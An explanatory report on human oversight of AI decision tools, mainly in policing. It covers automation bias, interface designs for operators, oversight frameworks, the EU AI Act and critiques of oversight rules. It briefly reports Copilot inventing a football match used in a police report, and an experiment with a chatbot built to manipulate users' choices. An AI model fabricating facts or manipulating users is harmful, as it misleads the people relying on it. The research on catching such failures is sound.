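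Vagle attributes the arrest to police relying on a computer program instead of investigating. If so, it fits weak automation bias, since contrary evidence was available to anyone who looked for it. But the police in West Fargo, North Dakota, said their errors included relying on a partner agency's use of AI tools. It remains unclear how much checking took place before the warrant. If investigators received a name from another agency without knowing how uncertain the match was, they were trusting colleagues rather than a machine. Automation bias also cannot fully explain why her alibi took more than five months to end the case. By then, prosecutors and jails in two states were involved, and they could all keep the case going without looking at the software's output.

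### The match that West Ham never played

In the West Midlands Police case, nobody checked a football match that Copilot had invented. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, made the preliminary finding that confirmation bias influenced how the force assessed Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans and argued for keeping them out (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*), though the case also looks like automation bias at first.

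The dates do not show whether the false claims influenced the original recommendation. The local safety advisory group met on 16 October 2025 and advised against giving the visiting fans any tickets. The police briefing at that meeting did not include the inaccuracies. The imaginary match appeared in a written report for a further meeting on 24 October, after public criticism of the advice. But Cooke thinks the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. The group also intended to use the written report to consider the matter afresh.

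The report's other errors are better evidence of confirmation bias, because they tended to support the force's position. The report said that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi Tel Aviv played Ajax in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a different match in Paris. The report also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, the person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi fan, apparently attacked by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Random mistakes should sometimes have made the fans look less dangerous.

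Copilot may have played a larger part than Cooke's January letter suggests. In February 2026, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee said it had seen confidential evidence about the source of the Amsterdam claims. A Sky News report carried by This is The Coast said some of the main claims had come from a Copilot query. Confirmation bias could still have played a part, because people choose what to ask. If an officer asked only for examples of disorder by Maccabi fans, Copilot would probably have given some, true or not, and they would have seemed to confirm the officer's concern.

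Local Government Lawyer reported that the committee also found the force had selected evidence partly to justify the ban. But the JC's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI to justify ban* quotes the committee as saying it was "difficult to pinpoint exactly why this inaccurate narrative took hold". That caution seems right, since nobody can reconstruct every step. For example, the force did not record its meeting with the Dutch police on 1 October, and the officer who attended threw away the handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

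Automation bias is a reasonable explanation for why whoever ran the search accepted the result. It fits the senior officers less well, because they may have thought they were reading a colleague's research rather than a machine's output. The chief constable told Cooke and Members of Parliament that the force had not used AI for the report, but later admitted that it had. The senior officers' failure was a more ordinary lapse in checking, since some of the material never passed through the force's intelligence unit and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Someone in that unit, less committed to the ban, might have looked up the match.

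## Designing interfaces and jobs for human oversight

Staff who had been told to be careful would probably still have missed the football match that Copilot invented. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), on bias in forensic mental health assessments, argues that self-awareness alone does not protect experts from bias and that they need structured external procedures. An employer can build such procedures into the operator's interface and job. Nearly all take working time, so the employer has to choose among them.

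### Judging the case first

Operators can record their own judgement before the software displays its advice. This makes them look at the evidence, because they have no advice to accept yet, and it gives the employer a record of what they would have decided alone.

The order in which people see information affects their judgement. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people in the United States judge products such as a camera and a dog leash from customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced people more if they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants often underestimated the summary's influence, so an employer cannot find out how far advice sways its staff just by asking them. The effect may differ at work, because participants were choosing products for an imaginary friend, whereas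 a screener who reads a risk score before the allegation has more reason to be careful but may have less time.

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may reject good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases, and they mostly kept their own. They switched 34 percent of the time when the AI was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13, so its advice corrected about seven errors and caused two or three.

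Asking operators to rate their confidence in their first judgement may help. When Cohen and colleagues had students rate their confidence in a puzzle answer from 1 to 5, each extra point was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. Switching less when confident is sensible if confident people are right more often. An employer can check whether this is true of its own staff by recording their confidence and later outcomes.

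Berger and colleagues suggest not showing the advice at all. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. If each person is right with probability *q*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is:

*aq* + *q*[*a*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *a*)]

The square brackets contain the share of cases in which the first person and the AI disagree. If people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the first person and the AI both get the right answer in 56 percent of cases and disagree in 38 percent. The second person gets 70 percent of the disagreements right, which brings the share of correct decisions to 82.6 percent.

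Across the ten datasets, this arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice, but it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The researchers simulated the arrangement from existing answers rather than trying it in a workplace. The arrangement would be risky for a police tool that shares its users' biases, because the officer and the tool would agree and no second person would look at the case.

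### Showing doubt and declining to answer

A confidence figure beside each recommendation directs attention to doubtful cases if the figures are calibrated. On a ranked list, the sum of the probabilities can be as useful as the individual figures. Suppose a crime-linkage tool lists 20 crimes and gives each a 1 percent chance of a link. The expected number of linked crimes on the list is 0.2, so at least four out of five such lists contain none. The tool could show the analyst this in one line above the list. The display takes little work to add, but someone has to keep collecting outcomes to check that the probabilities are still accurate.

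A tool can also abstain, giving no recommendation when its confidence is below a set level. Operators then have no bad recommendation to accept, and they know that the case needs their full attention. Labelling these cases "not assessed" would be safer than "no links found", which an analyst could take to mean that the tool has ruled links out.

When an AI system abstains from a case, a person has to handle it, so the amount of extra work depends on how well the system identifies the cases it would get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. At 200 cases a day, that is about 78 reviews for the first system and 59 for the second. A buyer who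 compared only their accuracy would miss that the first needs about a third more staff time.

### Sources and reasons

When each claim on the screen links to the record behind it, the operator can check it without searching. In the fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues, people caught about twice as many wrong answers when shown the relevant passages as when shown a fluent justification, but each correct judgement took 7.6 seconds longer, or about 25 minutes over 200 judgements. The link has to lead to the original record, because another summary may repeat the error. In Birmingham, requiring a link to a match report for every past incident would have exposed the invented match, because no report existed.

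Employers can also ask operators for a reason both when they accept advice and when they reject it, so that accepting is not easier. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt a quick reaction and make a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose.

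The evidence for cognitive forcing functions, which prompt people to think before accepting AI advice, is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did. They helped most among people with a high "need for cognition", which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes as a stable willingness to do mental work that isn't required. Employers most need these prompts for operators who accept advice without reading it, and if those operators tend to lack this trait, the prompts will help them least.

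In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. People with no protection followed 71.7 percent of its slanted recommendations, while those who saw a warning at the right moment followed 53.7 percent. Another group got the same warning but also had to write a response, and did not do detectably better than people with no protection. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is still a reason to try a brief warning before requiring a written response.

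Writing reasons also takes time. At 20 seconds each, reasons for 200 decisions take 67 minutes, or 14 percent of an eight-hour shift, and staff would soon start typing "agree" instead of explaining their decisions. It would be more practical to ask for reasons for every override, every acceptance that could do serious harm, and a random tenth of the other acceptances.

Operators want both ease of use and better decisions, but these conflict in interface design. *To Trust or to Think* found a trade-off between how much people liked and trusted a design and how well they performed with it. An employer that chooses software by user ratings may therefore pick the version that makes staff think least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate more friction than consumers. They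 may do so if their effort has some effect, but some of Allegheny's staff gave up on using written reasons to give feedback.

### Planting known errors

People miss rare things more often than common ones. Researchers have found this low-prevalence effect in radiologists and airport security staff, and it is likely to affect anyone who checks a system that is nearly always right. Airports use threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of guns or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, this gives screeners feedback they would otherwise seldom get, because real threats are rare. It also measures how well they are doing.

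Planted test cases can improve the detection of real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in a tenth of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback to a run of 250, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. But in a later experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the planted trials contained it. If this also holds for casework, planting wrong addresses will not help analysts notice that a suspect was in custody.

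If a system is wrong in 2 percent of 200 cases, adding ten cases with planted errors raises the total from four errors to 14 in 210 cases, or about 7 percent. At 2.4 minutes each, the added cases take 24 minutes a shift. Because the employer knows the right answers to these cases, it can measure how often operators catch errors, which it can't do in ordinary work. The main danger in police work is that somebody acts on a planted error. The software should reveal and withdraw the error as soon as the operator responds, and never attach invented evidence to a real person.

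### Twelve graders and eight tutors

Oversight can fail because people misunderstand the job or get bored with it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran co-design workshops, in which future users help design a product, for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The twelve participants, split into groups of three, were students and researchers in computer science or psychology with grading experience. In the first two-hour session, they had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. In the second, they built paper models of a better interface.

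Most participants started by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, which was slow and frustrating. Afterwards they thought it better to focus on unusual answers, marks of zero or full points, and students who had narrowly failed. One participant who looked for students the AI had unfairly failed had a better experience than the rest of the group. Others chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is understandable but a poor way to find errors.

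Participants wanted to know exactly what their role was, understand the AI's abilities and reasoning, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with others. Two groups removed the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it would draw them back into grading. Removing the button makes sense for someone who samples an automated system's work, but a child-protection screener has to decide every referral.

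Faas and colleagues turned these findings into twelve design considerations using SMART, a theory that good work should be stimulating, let people master it, give them autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. They chose not to present the considerations as rules because they can conflict. For example, a count of unchecked answers gives feedback on progress but can also push people into checking everything. A friendly AI "colleague" may make the work less lonely but also make the overseer less critical. The workshops did not measure whether any of the designs helped people catch more errors.

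The three-month study of university tutors, published in October 2026, put some of these ideas into practice. Faas and colleagues attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave them four questionnaires. Each tutor had to review at least five of the AI assistant's conversations with students every week. By the first workshop, the tutors were calling this task boring and tiring.

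In week nine the researchers made six changes. They added a filter for choosing conversations, a way to save some for later, an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback, a page for sharing conversations with other tutors, and messages to students. They also revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback. Tutors most valued the filter and the sharing page. Afterwards, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery, though all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable than before. The sharing page may have made them notice how little contact they had with other tutors. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group.

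The tutors had no agreed standard, and the interface could not make up for that. They contradicted one another, and one noticed that they had treated a behaviour as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. A police force that asks officers to report "bad" recommendations has the same problem unless it specifies whether "bad" means inaccurate, unfair or useless.

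### Oversight beyond the single case

The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It separates a task, such as planning patrols with a crime map, from the oversight of that task, and divides oversight into three levels. A sergeant who rejects tonight's map is doing real-time oversight. An analyst who notices over several months that the maps keep missing rural burglaries, and has the developers retrain the system, is doing systemic oversight. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. The same person can work at more than one level, but each level needs its own information and powers, because the sergeant can't see a pattern that appears only across hundreds of maps and the analyst learns of tonight's error too late to stop the patrol.

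At each level, overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then watch what happens. Gaube and colleagues list five conditions for this to work. The cases and experiments already described include failures of each condition.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The information is available | The linked crime is ranked 200th and the screen shows 20 |
| The overseer notices it | Students in a flight simulator follow a wrong instruction without checking the gauges |
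| The overseer interprets it correctly | A screener reads a score of 15 out of 20 as a three-in-four chance |
| The overseer is able and willing to act | Officers in Berlin feel strong pressure to follow the map |
| A workable intervention exists | An officer has one second to judge a weapon alert |

This is more useful than a general call for a "human in the loop", because each failure needs a different remedy. For example, better explanations would not have helped the officers in Berlin, and an analyst who never sees the right crime would not benefit from more authority.

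The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what, how often, and with what power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using it in the hiring example showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and each might leave it to the other. The template evidently helps people ask good questions. But the framework defines effective oversight as making harm less likely and less severe, and these four exercises did not measure harm.

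### What a caseload allows

No interface can make up for giving an operator too many cases. An operator who gets 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks. The following table allows an hour for breaks and handover.

| Minutes per proper check | Alerts one operator can check | Operators needed for 200 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 200 | 1 |
| 5 | 84 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 42 | 4.8 |

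If a proper check takes five minutes, one operator with 420 minutes to review 200 alerts will leave 116 without one, whatever the policy requires. The employer can hire more people, reduce the number of alerts, or decide openly which ones get only a quick look. Spending one minute on each of 150 alerts would leave 5.4 minutes for each of the other 50, but this works only if the operator can tell which 50 need the extra time. Investigators' demands for fast results and for a person to assess every one conflict unless the employer pays for more staff.

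Extra time helps only if operators know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, obvious failures or hidden defects. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident. They ran generic checks that did not expose the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Training should therefore use the system's own past errors and teach the specific check that reveals each one. For Allegheny's faulty scores, that check was to compare the score with the family's original records. Someone has to keep the examples up to date, because a new version of the model may fail in new ways.

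Operators also need to learn how their decisions turned out. An employer could send crime analysts a monthly list of the links between crimes that they accepted or rejected, with what investigators later found. Many rejected links will have no result because nobody pursued them, so the list should include some practice cases from solved crime series.

Varied work may help people stay attentive, though neither study by Faas and colleagues tested this. Letting operators choose their cases makes the work more interesting, but it also lets them avoid the dull ones, where errors may go unnoticed for months. A simple compromise is to assign some cases at random and let operators choose the rest.

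Operators who disagree with the system need protection from targets that reward quick acceptance of its advice. An employer should not discipline an operator for a high number of overrides, since that operator may have received more bad advice than others. It is fairer to test whether operators catch errors planted in the advice. Becker and colleagues note that airport screeners must take further training if their monthly performance falls below a set standard.

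### Redesigning a tool that ranks crimes

An employer could combine these measures in a crime-linkage tool like LATIS. Before seeing the list, an analyst can read the index offence and write down which of the offender's actions are unusual and what would rule out a link, even though no analyst can judge 37,000 crimes in advance.

The tool then adds up the probabilities for its top 20 crimes to get the expected number of linked crimes among them. If the total is below, say, 0.5, it reports that it has no good candidates and offers a search by the analyst's own criteria. Otherwise it shows the 20 crimes in random order, without their scores. The analyst compares each with the index offence in the behavioural matrix, which links to the original statements, and records a judgement and a confidence rating. The score and the coloured cells appear only after that. *A Forensic Science-Based Model*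 recommends a similar procedure, Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, which controls when an expert sees potentially biasing information.

This design delays the ranked list that analysts asked for. At four minutes per crime, the first judgements of 20 crimes take 80 minutes. If the analyst and the tool disagree about a third of the crimes, a second analyst judges those seven without seeing the score or the first analyst's answer, which takes another 28 minutes. The total of 108 minutes is within the usual length of a session in the LATIS evaluation, but it leaves no time for searching other databases. In an urgent case, the analyst could judge only the top five crimes this way.

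The tool occasionally includes a crime that investigators have already ruled out, gives it a falsely high score, and reveals this as soon as the analyst responds. If the tool ranks suspects instead of crimes, it should hide names, photographs and ethnicity until the analyst has assessed the other evidence. When the analyst accepts a suspect, the tool should open a list of independent checks, such as where the person was at the time, rather than a request for an arrest.

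An entry in the log might look like this.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| First judgement | Probably not linked, confidence 2 out of 5 |
| Tool's estimate | 0.62, model version 4 |
| Sources opened | Both victims' statements |
| Second analyst | Probably linked |
| Final decision | Investigate further |
| Reason | The offender used the same unusual phrase |
| Outcome | To be added when known |

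Once outcomes are known, the employer can sort decisions into the four groups that Mishra and colleagues use: following right advice, following wrong advice, rejecting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The first judgement shows whether the advice changed anything. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when advice matches what a person already thought, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. The analyst in the example changed a hesitant "no" to "investigate further" after seeing the score, so the advice probably had some influence.

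Nobody has tested this combination of measures. A police force could test it on solved series that its analysts do not know, randomly assigning each series to the old screen or the new one and counting the true links found, the false links pursued and the minutes spent. If analysts take longer with the new screen and find no more true links, the force should remove the extra steps.

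## Responsibility and the law on human oversight

Operators ask for control over decisions partly because somebody has to answer for them, however good the screen is. People who expect to take the blame, as some of the Scottish officers did, have good reason to want the power to refuse bad advice.

This rests on the old principle that people are responsible for a harm only to the extent that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have acted differently. Without "should have known", anyone could avoid blame by not asking questions. An officer who ignores a warning on the screen can't plead ignorance. If the screen showed no warning, the officer has a better excuse, and whoever designed or bought the software has more to explain.

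### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares people who operate automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When such a system fails, the nearest person may take the blame for something they had little power to prevent, while the technology's reputation survives. This can happen without anyone planning it, because of how engineers divided the work and how journalists report the accident.

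At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

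Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots failed to recover, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun replacing these sensors because of icing, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that standard, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed if the handover goes wrong.

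Operators in such cases are sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver had been looking down, possibly at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was unlikely to be at fault. The driver's mistake does not justify the company escaping blame.

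Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while showing technicians a reading of no dose. The press blamed the computer, partly because the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when the manufacturer's fault was already clear. Blame seems most likely to fall on the operator when an accident becomes news before anyone understands it. Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't establish how often it happens, and they concern public blame more than legal liability.

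Ben Green (2021) describes a close parallel in policing in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match. The three companies behind the software blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but had not made the decision to give detectives a tool that was so often wrong.

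### A car stopped for its route

The US Border Patrol uses software that searches records from number-plate cameras for driving patterns it classes as suspicious, and officers then pull the cars over. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) cites several such stops, including one of a woman on a road trip across several states. The article is an opinion piece based on reports by journalists and civil-liberties campaigners, and does not report how often these stops uncover a crime.

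Suppose an officer gets an alert like this, with no reasons attached, and stops the car. The officer has control, since nobody forced the stop, but knows very little. Imagine the software checks a million drivers, of whom 100 are smuggling. If it flags 80 of the smugglers and only one in 1,000 of everyone else, it will still flag about 1,000 innocent drivers, and only 7 percent of its alerts will be right. With better software, half the alerts might be right, but the officer would see the same word, "suspicious", in both cases.

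This does not excuse the officer entirely. Officers know when an alert comes without reasons, and they can look for some before stopping the car. They also remain responsible for how they treat the driver. But the weak grounds for the stop are mostly the fault of the people who decided which routes count as suspicious, and of managers who could have checked how often the alerts were right.

American law lets officers act on suspicions they can't explain themselves. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed police to stop a man because of another department's bulletin, as long as the issuing department had specific facts to justify suspicion. A software alert resembles such a bulletin, except that there may be no colleague who knows the facts. An immigration officer testified in Oregon that a raid had followed a lead from a program called ELITE, and that he did not know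 what data its recommendations came from. If nobody else can explain the lead either, a court cannot judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

According to Laperruque, the software's part in several of the car stops became known only because drivers asked questions or went to court. An officer who gives another reason for a stop becomes responsible for the deception, which is worse than having trusted a bad alert. The deception also hides the software's role from the judge, which protects the system from scrutiny.

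Sometimes the employer discourages officers from using the control they have. Bennie Thompson, a member of Congress, has said immigration officials described a match by their face-recognition app as "definitive" and told him that an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. If his account is accurate, the people who wrote the policy bear much of the responsibility for any wrongful detention.

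### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what a person overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to do. Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system, while Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses it. An annex lists the high-risk uses. Its policing entries cover systems that assess people or evidence, so a tool that profiles drivers would probably count, but a map that only forecasts burglaries by grid square may not.

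The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the legal text, and the law firm DLA Piper summarises the abilities the article requires. The table shows how these apply to the route alert.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it would mean for the officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Knowing that the software has no information about why people travel |
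| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that an alert can make an innocent explanation sound like an excuse |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "suspicious" means a 7 percent chance or a 50 percent chance |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Letting the car go, and cancelling the alert so that the next patrol doesn't stop it |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | Suspending the alerts after a run of bad ones |

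These requirements quite closely match what operators ask for, and the one on interpretation is more useful than a general right to an explanation. The requirement on awareness of automation bias is the weakest. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A provider could perhaps comply by adding a warning to the manual, which would do little to help the driver.

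Checking whether a provider has complied is also difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests do not easily cover effective oversight. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a stop button exists, but finding out whether officers notice bad alerts requires an experiment using cases with known answers. The paper also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

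Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd or a photo database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each would wrongly accept a false match 30 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would accept it 9 percent of the time. But two people who only compare the same two photographs are likely to make the same mistake, so the rule would be more effective if it required the second person to check other evidence.

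The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those are the fields in which a false match can most easily get someone detained. Article 26 would still help, because it forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face match from recorded images.

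Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This matters because a provider can build an override button but cannot give an officer time to use it or protection from a supervisor who dislikes overrides. The duty falls on the organisation, where Elish's cases suggest it belongs. But IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that if a system does harm, it will matter how closely people followed the instructions for overseeing it. A provider could then blame a user for missing one instruction in a long manual.

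### Duties that do not apply yet

None of these high-risk duties is in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, including policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The content of Articles 14 and 26 did not change.

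Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that buys an existing product in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applied. Forces that want the protections sooner can write them into the contract.

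The amending law also weakened a duty that already applied to all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. Until December 2027, this weaker duty is the Act's main training requirement for people who read risk scores at work.

### Britain and two American states

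British law uses a vaguer test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act has no list like Article 14's, so it does not say whether an officer needs to know a tool's error rate. A supervisor who approves 200 alerts in an hour is surely not meaningfully involved, but an officer who spends two minutes reading each alert without seeing any reasons for it is a harder case.

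Britain's police chiefs also have a non-statutory covenant on AI, adopted in 2023, which commits them to principles such as transparency, explainability and accountability. It was already in place when West Midlands Police relied on the fictitious football match that Copilot had generated. Such principles can help a force write its own rules, but someone outside the force must be able to enforce them.

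Some American states have passed narrower laws on police reports that AI drafts from an officer's notes or body-camera recordings. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* identifies two such laws. Utah requires each report to include a disclaimer, and its author to certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California also requires a disclaimer, and makes agencies keep the first AI draft and a record of later changes.

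Utah's certificate relies on officers being able to find the errors. Some errors are obvious, such as when software picked up the sound of a film and reported that an officer had turned into a frog. But in an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, experienced officers missed many of the errors in prewritten reports, including a false statement that the suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and might have been more careful with a real case. Even so, the certificate could make an officer responsible for a false statement that the software generated and the officer missed. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have warned officers that certifying a false report would have "devastating" consequences for them as well as for the case.

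California's record fixes part of this problem, although it does not make errors easier to notice. If the first draft wrongly mentions a knife, a court can see that the error came from the software. The department can also count how often its officers miss such errors, and stop using the product if they miss too many.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

All these rules assume that a person can catch the software's errors. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on government algorithms and found the same assumption throughout. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some direct staff to use their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption. In London, for example, police using live face recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually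 were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green also argues that requiring oversight that does not work can be worse than doing nothing, because it makes a bad tool look safe enough to buy. Officials can praise the software as more accurate than their staff, then answer its critics by saying that staff check every decision. When something goes wrong, the staff take the blame. Elish explains how operators end up in that position, and Green adds that laws requiring oversight can put them there.

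Green's main legal example is less convincing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS, provided that it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. But a score can change some sentences as one consideration among several, without determining any of them. The better criticism is that judges cannot reliably tell how much a score has influenced them, so the court's condition is almost impossible to check.

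Green would make an agency justify a tool before adopting it, rather than remove the human and let the software decide. Green would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the tool is accurate and suits the decision. Decisions that depend on weighing individual circumstances would stay with people unless there was good evidence that the tool helped them. The agency would also have to test whether people decide better with the tool, first with members of the public and then with its own staff. It would have to publish the results, and could not use the tool until a public review had approved it.

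Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the AI Act has requirements on risk management, data quality and accuracy as well as oversight, and that the evidence is more mixed than Green suggests. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners caught many faulty scores. In the later Colorado trial, workers who could see a score and freely overrule it had better results than workers without one. Defenders can also object that Green often compares people using an algorithm with the algorithm alone, while many agencies are choosing between people with a tool and people without it.

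Oversight also has purposes besides accuracy. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, list dignity, legitimacy and accountability among them, though they doubt that people oversee algorithms well. Human oversight lets a driver argue with an officer or a parent explain something to a caseworker, but this is a benefit only if the officer or caseworker can change the decision.

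Green's demand for evidence before adoption still holds after these replies, and it is compatible with Article 14. Green accepts that better design might improve oversight and calls this an open empirical question. An agency can answer it for a particular tool by testing that tool with its own staff. The requirement for public approval is harder to defend, because a majority may approve a system whose mistakes harm a minority. The proposal also places the burden of proof on software but not on existing practice, even where that practice is as unfair as the Boston housing clerks' was.

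### The people on the other side of the decision

Some objections would remain even if oversight were perfect. An officer who judged every route alert correctly still could not decide whether the state should record everybody's journeys. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) makes the related complaint that research on oversight usually examines whether the professional keeps good judgement. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision.

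In Milwaukee, Haque and colleagues showed an experimental crime map to seven law enforcement agents, 39 residents and 14 people with technical backgrounds. Many residents questioned its purpose. Some suspected police would use it to write more tickets instead of making anyone safer, and several wanted officers to be accountable for how they behave on the street, including whether their reports are true. Others liked the map and thought it would help them choose a home or a school.

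The groups also used the map differently. When asked to place five patrol cars, most residents spread them out so that more neighbourhoods would see the police, while the agents put them closer together so that backup would be near. Neither choice is an error, and a more accurate forecast would not settle which is better. None of the agents changed the map's settings, but residents tried different ones and learned that this moved the hotspots. A force that consulted only its officers would have missed most of this. The findings can't be generalised to everyone the police deal with, though, because 49 of the 60 participants were 30 or younger and the study did not specifically recruit people whom police had stopped because of a forecast.

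Ji also criticises "recourse", which means telling people what they could change to get a different result. Recourse can help someone who has been refused a loan. But the driver would be advised to take a more ordinary route next time, so an innocent person would have to change their behaviour to suit the software. Ji's paper is a philosophical argument without data and mostly concerns life choices such as careers, so not all of it applies to policing. Its proposal that institutions should acknowledge and repair what people lose when AI-mediated decisions fail does apply directly to Angela Lipps, who went to jail after a false face match. A timely override would have spared her jail, but afterwards she needed an apology and compensation, which operators cannot give.

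Rules on human involvement can leave the affected person with fewer rights. In Britain, people subject to a significant decision made by software alone normally have the right to be told about it, respond to it, contest it and have a person review it. These safeguards do not apply if an officer was meaningfully involved. The driver can still complain or sue, but first has to find out that software was involved, and the officer at the window may be the only person who could tell them.

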